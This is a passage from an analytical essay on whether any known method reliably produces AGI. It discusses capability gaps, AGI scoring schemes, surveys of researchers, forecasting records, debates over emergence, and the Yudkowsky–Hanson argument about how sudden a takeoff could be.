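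Genewein and colleagues also list longer working memory and robust decision-making among the missing ingredients. Decision-making is hard to learn from records of other people's decisions. For example, suppose a model learns from doctors' notes that leave out the test results the doctors saw. When a doctor prescribes antibiotics, the patient usually has a bacterial infection. If the model then prescribes antibiotics itself, it may treat its own prescription as evidence of an infection. It can correct this mistake by acting and observing what happens, which is one reason to train models in interactive environments.

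Genewein and colleagues think that some additions like these are necessary for AGI, but call them "evolutions" of the current approach because large groups of researchers are already working on them. They would call a completely new architecture or way of training a paradigm shift. They think today's approach may develop fairly smoothly into AGI, mostly through added components, though they can't rule out that some flaws will require major changes.

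### New concepts from raw data

A deeper limit may be that models learn mostly from concepts people have already formed. Alexander Lerchner, another co-author, calls this the abstraction barrier. Genewein and colleagues illustrate it with a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. Today's models learned those concepts from people, who formed them over centuries by observing the world, proposing explanations and testing them.

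This argument is a good reason to doubt that training on text alone leads to unlimited scientific progress, but a weaker reason to doubt that it leads to AGI. No person in 1600 could have worked out general relativity from a library either, and the median person today never invents a scientific concept. If AGI means roughly the median person's level on most cognitive tasks, a system could reach it without inventing scientific concepts. Genewein and colleagues accordingly discuss the barrier mainly as an obstacle between AGI and superintelligence.

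The mathematical results of 2026 also make a strict version of the barrier hard to defend. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for years, so it can clearly do more than repeat existing work. But these proofs are little evidence that AI could discover an idea like force, because the objects in mathematics are already expressed in symbols. To discover force, someone first has to notice that falling stones, tides and planets have something in common, and then find a way to measure it.

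### Counting the missing parts

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) offers a way to measure what AI still lacks. It defines AGI as AI that can think at least as broadly and as well as an educated adult, and divides this standard into ten abilities taken from the theory behind most modern IQ tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, so a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
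| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in about two years, but the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero. Nobody seems to have published scores on this scale for the leading models of 2026.

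Adding up the points assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in any other. A system that forgot each day's work overnight would still score 90 if it had full marks everywhere else. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an extreme weakness in one area usually impairs a person's whole functioning, and proposes averages that penalise uneven scores. One of these, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5 gets a total of zero because its memory score is zero. Raising that memory score to 1 would lift the geometric mean to about 49, but the ordinary total only from 57 to 58. Neither change seems right, so the size of the remaining gap depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of formula.

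The list may also be incomplete. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the list excludes the ability to act autonomously, and that the definition leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough. A system with 100 points might still need a person to decide what it should do next.

A list of missing abilities is also different from a list of missing components. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) examines whether developers can meet each requirement within the current approach or whether it is a structural gap. A low score doesn't show which is the case. GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning about new problems, which might have looked structural in 2023, but GPT-5 scored 7 after developers added reinforcement learning and longer reasoning to the same basic approach. Long-term memory could improve in a similar way, or it could require networks that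 learn in a completely different way.

The missing-parts claim is therefore true of the systems researchers have measured, but it is the most likely of the three to become outdated, because each new generation of models can make part of the list obsolete.

### What researchers think

Genewein and colleagues write that there is "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI, but they don't cite a survey. The closest evidence is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The expert panel behind the study named several of the same gaps, including continual learning and long-term planning, and added causal reasoning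 and memory of past events.

The survey has clear limits. Of its 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025). Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about (only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI), so the 76% is probably a share of the people interested in AGI rather than of all 475. The question is also ambiguous, because someone who counted reinforcement learning on harder tasks as "scaling up" might answer differently from someone who thought only of larger models and more text.

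The answers are also old now, since the society published the report in March 2025, before GPT-5. In the same survey, 61.8% of those who answered thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. This looks doubtful after neural networks produced proofs of major theorems in 2026. But symbolic programs such as Lean checked many of those proofs, so the prediction wasn't entirely wrong.

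Even the report was not uniformly pessimistic. Its chapter on embodied AI suggests that researchers may already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks for an agent with human-level performance across many tasks, and that there is no intrinsic obstacle to building one.

No later survey seems to have repeated the question about scaling. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that a panel of experts and successful forecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact between mid-2025 and April–May 2026. This doesn't directly answer the scaling question, because AI can have a large impact without being AGI, and people who expect AGI sooner may also expect someone to invent the missing parts. But it suggests that repeating the 2025 survey might give a more optimistic result.

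Well-known researchers disagree. Fortune (2025) quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that "just scaling up" language models would not reach human-level AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the approach, called them a rehearsal for AGI (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). But Liao and colleagues cite Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the models of the time had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Duignan (2026), in *Chapter 8 AGI-ism*, quotes a Nature article claiming that the problem of creating AGI "has been solved".

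Others don't take a side. *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a blog post that collects such remarks, quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman as saying "it's hard to know what we need". Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said it splits its effort about equally between scaling and new ideas, which makes sense for a company that doesn't know whether scaling will be enough.

Many of these people have a stake in the answer. Fortune notes that optimistic predictions help justify enormous spending on chips and power. Sceptics can have a stake too. Sutton, for example, has an interest in a company built on the idea that today's models don't learn properly.

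### The claim after GPT-6

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that, for him personally, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition of AGI or a test for it, and that researchers have no generally accepted test.

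If Huang is right, the no-procedure claim is false, because OpenAI could presumably train another such model in the same way. The no-theory claim could still be true, as it was for bread.

Astra's results rule out some older descriptions of what AI lacks. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent enters unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and has to work out the goal and the rules. This tests learning and decision-making in an interactive setting, which Genewein and colleagues list as a weakness. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. The difference between the two scores shows that a weakness can come from the software around a model rather than the model itself. But remembering what happened earlier in a game is much easier than building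 on years of experience, and the benchmark's developers warn that a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI.

Other results are much more uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because some tests are harder than others. Still, it would be strange for a person with unusual mathematical ability to fail often at routine office software. The pattern fits a training method that works best where developers can produce endless tasks and grade them reliably.

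Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed a test of breadth that makes this kind of unevenness easier to see. It has ten very different tasks, and they would count success at eight by a single system as strong evidence of generality. AGI Society makes a similar point about OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, where a more capable internal model found the proof and Astra formalised and checked it. The combined abilities of several models are not evidence that any one of them is general, though they would count towards a patchwork AGI.

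The past few years also give some support to the view that the recipe can grow into a method. The recipe was incomplete in 2023, and developers have since made large gains by adding long reasoning, large-scale reinforcement learning and better tools. They made progress on reasoning without abandoning large neural networks. But each addition had to be invented and tested, and nobody could have known beforehand which ones would work. The no-procedure claim is therefore still better supported, but the evidence for it is weaker than it was when the AAAI ran its survey.

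## What follows if no such method exists

If nobody has a procedure that would reliably produce general intelligence, that alone is not enough to establish when or how AGI will arrive. Some people conclude from it that AGI and any takeoff must be far off, and others that general intelligence will have to emerge from many parts because nobody can design it as a whole. A third possible conclusion is that a takeoff would be more sudden, because a single missing idea could put a large stock of computing power to use. Each of these conclusions needs further evidence.

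### Why a missing method doesn't mean a long wait

The argument for a long wait also requires that people can't build general intelligence without a method and that nobody will find one soon.

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) warned against treating ignorance as "a positive knowledge of intractability". Not knowing where your keys are doesn't mean they are far away. But a long search without success is some evidence of difficulty, and researchers have been looking for a way to build general intelligence for about 70 years. A crude rule gives a 50% chance of success by the time the total search has doubled. Measuring the search in years gives a 12.5% chance of success in the next ten. But if total research effort doubles every three years, it will be about ten times as large in a decade, and the same rule gives 90%. Neither figure is reliable, since anyone who used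 this rule in 1960 would have expected success within a few years. The difference between them does show that the estimate depends heavily on how fast the search is growing.

The other premise, that people need a method, has an obvious counterexample in evolution. Yudkowsky's essay lists five proposals for building AI without understanding intelligence:

- Buy a supercomputer as powerful as a brain and run the best neural networks on it.
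- Wait for the internet to become complex enough.
- Program in an enormous number of common-sense facts.
- Copy a human brain in detail.
- Evolve an AI.

He accepted that copying a brain and evolving an AI would eventually work, although evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon. So evolution shows that intelligence can arise without a theory, but not that it can arise quickly. Foresight Institute's *The Black Box Fallacy* points out that octopuses, birds and primates evolved intelligence separately, which suggests that intelligence doesn't depend on a single lucky accident. But only the primate line reached the human level.

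Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is a better counterexample because it has worked within a few decades. Yudkowsky made no concession for the supercomputer proposal, which is fairly close to what AI laboratories have since done, though they also needed huge amounts of text. In *SEQ RERUN Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a 2012 discussion of the essay, a reader replied that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that people don't understand but that outperform other methods. The reader was right, and the systems have since become far more general. This doesn't show that the same approach will produce AGI, nor does it answer Yudkowsky's other objection, that people who don't know how their AI works have no grounds for predicting that it will turn out well.

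Automated researchers might also find the missing method. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. It arrives, roughly, when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

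If they are right, people's present ignorance of the method is a poor guide to how long the search will take. But automated researchers do best on problems where progress can be scored, and nobody has a reliable way to score progress towards general intelligence. They could improve results on every available benchmark and still miss the idea that general intelligence requires. A long wait remains possible, but predicting one requires separate evidence, such as a specific obstacle that more research is unlikely to remove.

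### Todd's scoring of the forecasters

Recent forecasts mostly underestimated AI progress, even though AI predictions have a reputation for being too optimistic. Good's 1978 date for an explosion in science is one of many examples of such optimism. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

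Todd includes his own forecasts from August 2025, when he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also reports that most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April.

In the most relevant case, a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, almost 30 years earlier than that estimate. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds more important open problems by October. In 2024, somebody could reasonably have said that nobody knew how to make a machine solve such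 problems, but would have been wrong to conclude that machines must be decades away from doing it. Todd made a similar mistake, giving AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by December 2027.

However, these misses are not independent. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have forecast too low on mathematics, programming and task length, so a dozen missed forecasts may reflect only one or two mistakes. Todd thinks he had corrected his mistake by the end of 2025. Forecasters who have since adjusted to the faster trend could now forecast too high if progress slows.

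The result also depends on whose forecasts are in the sample. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They slightly overestimated AI progress in repairing software and underestimated it in hacking contests. They expected leading AI companies to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

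In the same survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected them later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree by decades about AGI if only one of them thinks the benchmarks measure most of what matters. Todd's record on short-term forecasts is therefore weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

Some forecasts also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described a takeoff during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure later revised to about 75%. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now. Benchmark scores can rise much faster than the economy changes,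 and AGI requires abilities that benchmarks may not cover.

Forecasters don't underestimate every technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in its tournament overestimated the development of climate technology. Todd's results are a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI will take a long time to do something, but they don't justify moving every forecast earlier.

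### Why an unplanned arrival need not come from many parts

Even if nobody can design general intelligence, it could arise in a single model, not only from the interaction of many systems. Over the last decade, developers have built large neural networks without designing their abilities, and general intelligence could appear in one the same way.

Ruling out a deliberate design makes the remaining routes more likely, but not certain. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that AGI arrives by some date through a method people understand, 30% that it arrives through a single model nobody understands, 10% that it arrives through a network of AI systems, and 20% that it doesn't arrive by then. If she learns that the first route is impossible and has no reason to change the relative odds of the rest, the chance of a network rises from 10% to about 17%, the chance of a single model rises from 30% to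 50%, and the chance of no AGI by that date rises from 20% to about 33%.

People who don't know how to build a mind may also not know how to make one by joining many programs. Minsky's parts had to join in very special ways, and people may lack a method for making those connections as much as for building the parts.

### Yudkowsky's objection to "emergence"

Yudkowsky made a more basic complaint in *The Futility of Emergence*, a 2007 essay on the site Read the Sequences. He argued that people often offer "emergence" as the whole explanation, but someone who learns that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon can't make any new prediction about how a mind will behave. He suggested deleting "emergent" from such a sentence to see whether its meaning changes, or replacing it with "magical". He had no objection to saying that one thing "emerges from" another if a specific model follows, as when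 quantum electrodynamics describes how chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms.

*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* applies the same criticism to the internet. Interviewers often asked Yudkowsky whether intelligence would emerge once the internet was as huge and complex as the brain. The idea compares two large, complicated things without explaining how either could produce thought.

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* defends the word "emergent." Calling consciousness emergent means that it arises from simpler things that aren't conscious, and not every phenomenon arises from things that lack it. This is right, and it applies to general intelligence too. If general intelligence is emergent in a network of AI systems, then no single member already had it, which rules out a network that depends on one generally intelligent orchestrator. But calling general intelligence emergent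 doesn't give us a reason to expect it.

*Is Emergence Magic?* quotes an exchange in which a commenter asked whether superconductivity and ferromagnetism were perfect examples of emergence. Yudkowsky agreed, but added, "So are non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism." Similarly, a network that solves every human task and one that produces only spam both have emergent behaviour. *Is Emergence Magic?* objects that Yudkowsky argued against weak versions of the idea and ignored its best philosophers. Bedau's definition, for instance, implies that people have to run the system to find out what it does, but it doesn't help predict what they will find.

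### An account with moving parts

The best answer to Yudkowsky is to replace the word with a mechanism, such as agents that trade tasks, specialise through different training or experience, and check one another's work. This account makes predictions, some of which could turn out to be false.

If trade contributes to a network's intelligence, the network should be able to become more capable even if none of its members does. A researcher could test this by keeping a group of agents unchanged and improving only the system they use to find and pay each other. The group should then start to succeed at kinds of tasks it used to fail. If its abilities grow only when someone installs a better model, most of the intelligence probably comes from the model.

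If a group's ability comes from specialisation, replacing its specialists with copies of the strongest general model, with the same tools and budget, should make it do worse. Current systems would often fail this test, because many of their "specialists" are already copies of one model with different instructions.

Checking allows more exact predictions. Suppose agents propose 1,000 answers, of which 200 are right, and a checker approves 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones:

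| Who checks the answers | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One checker | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Two checkers with the same blind spots | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Two checkers with independent errors | 162 | 8 | 95% |

The second checker is very useful, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A group should therefore gain more from adding a different kind of checker than from adding another copy. If the checkers approve half of all wrong answers, as they might with business strategies, only 31% of the answers that one checker approves will be right. So groups should succeed first where checks are reliable. The large formal proofs of 2026 fit this prediction well, though single models also do best in fields with reliable checks.

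An account like this meets Yudkowsky's standard, but it only predicts which tasks groups will do well. To predict that a group will become generally intelligent, it would also have to explain how agents divide up an unfamiliar task and recognise a good result when no reliable check exists. An explanation that detailed would probably give engineers much of what they need to build such a group. So the stronger the grounds for expecting general intelligence to emerge from many parts, the closer we probably are to having a method for building it.

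### One missing idea and a stock of chips

If no such method exists yet, companies will keep buying chips while researchers look for one. If the computation used in the largest training runs kept growing about fourfold a year, a project that found the method five years from now could apply about 1,000 times as much computation to it as a project that found it today. A long wait could therefore make a takeoff more sudden.

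Computing power can count as unused even when the chips are busy running existing models, if better software would let them do far more valuable work. Suppose current models lack only a way to keep learning from their work, and that adding it would turn them into expert researchers. By Chan and colleagues' rough estimate, OpenAI's computing power could then run the equivalent of 20 million such researchers. If the new technique worked on existing models, the change might take weeks, rather than the years needed to build chip factories.

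The argument depends on the assumption that only one idea is missing. There would also be no method if a hundred ideas were missing, and each of them might then add a little to what AI can do. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he doubts, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI architecture and quickly pulls ahead.

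But many small ideas could also lead to a sudden change. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky mentioned a suggestion by Peter Cheeseman that general AI mostly doesn't work until all its parts are in place, and then changes as dramatically as in the transition from chimpanzees to humans (Yudkowsky and Hanson). Suppose a job requires ten different abilities and fails if any one fails. A system that is 50% reliable at each would finish the job about 0.1% of the time. At 90% it would finish 35% of the time, and at 99% about 90%. Someone who tracked only finished jobs would see a jump that they could have predicted by measuring each ability.

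### One key insight or many small ones

Hanson's case against a single key insight goes back to at least 1998. In a mailing-list message that Yudkowsky quoted, Hanson argued that if half a dozen big insights explained most AI progress, they would fit on one short page. Anyone who understood the page would then be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else, which was far from true. Yudkowsky replied by citing Orr's finding that the mutations behind evolutionary adaptation fit an exponential distribution, in which most steps are small but a few are much larger.

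Hanson also doubted that an insight in one area would help in all the others. He told the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016) that intelligence is probably divided up much as an economy is divided into industries. Google's advances in software gave it a large advantage in its own industry, but a small one relative to the world economy. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he added that academics like to reduce a subject to a simple essence, while organisms and industries improve through many little things.

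The strongest evidence against him came from systems with very simple designs. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from 2017, replaced two neural networks with one, learned by playing against itself, and surpassed human play within three days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side. Go is a single game with fixed rules, so the result could only be weak evidence about general intelligence. But in a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Kokotajlo extended the point to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used a simple standard design and a great deal of computation to beat many specialised programs without extra training for the task.

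Language models also weaken Hanson's comparison with industries. A better way to train them can improve translation, programming and legal research at the same time, as if one invention had helped both farms and steelworks. Hanson was probably right that intelligence requires an enormous number of small pieces of knowledge, but he was wrong to expect that people would have to add most of them separately. With a single training method, a model can learn millions of them from text, so an insight about how to learn can matter far more than an insight about any one subject.

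Hanson's predictions about computing power were better than Yudkowsky's. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* mocked people who expected enough money and hardware to solve the problem of AI, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an online comparison of the two men's predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's estimate that a mind as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Hanson expected success to come when cheaper hardware let people "implement old methods more vigorously". That happened with AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the deep learning boom in 2012, whose developers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. From then until 2020, the computation used in AI training runs doubled about every six months, a total increase of roughly 65,000-fold.

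This record is evidence against a takeoff in which one idea makes most of the world's chips unnecessary. It doesn't prove that a mind running on a desktop computer is impossible, since the right algorithm may still be undiscovered.

Hanson's one-page test gives a mixed result today. The main steps for building a language model fit on a page, including a few large ideas such as the transformer and training on reasoning. But someone who had read only that page couldn't build a leading model without thousands of small improvements, suitable data, chips, and people who know what usually goes wrong. In *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson asks for a systematic comparison of AI with other software to see whether AI's gains come in larger jumps. A few famous examples can't settle that, because people remember the big successes and forget the small ones.

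The history of language models suggests that progress comes from a few important insights whose benefits take time to arrive. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-3 until 2020, after developers had scaled up the design. Reasoning models brought a faster jump, but rivals caught up within months. The missing idea could still take effect much sooner, especially if developers could add it to models they have already trained, because they would already have the chips and most of the knowledge.
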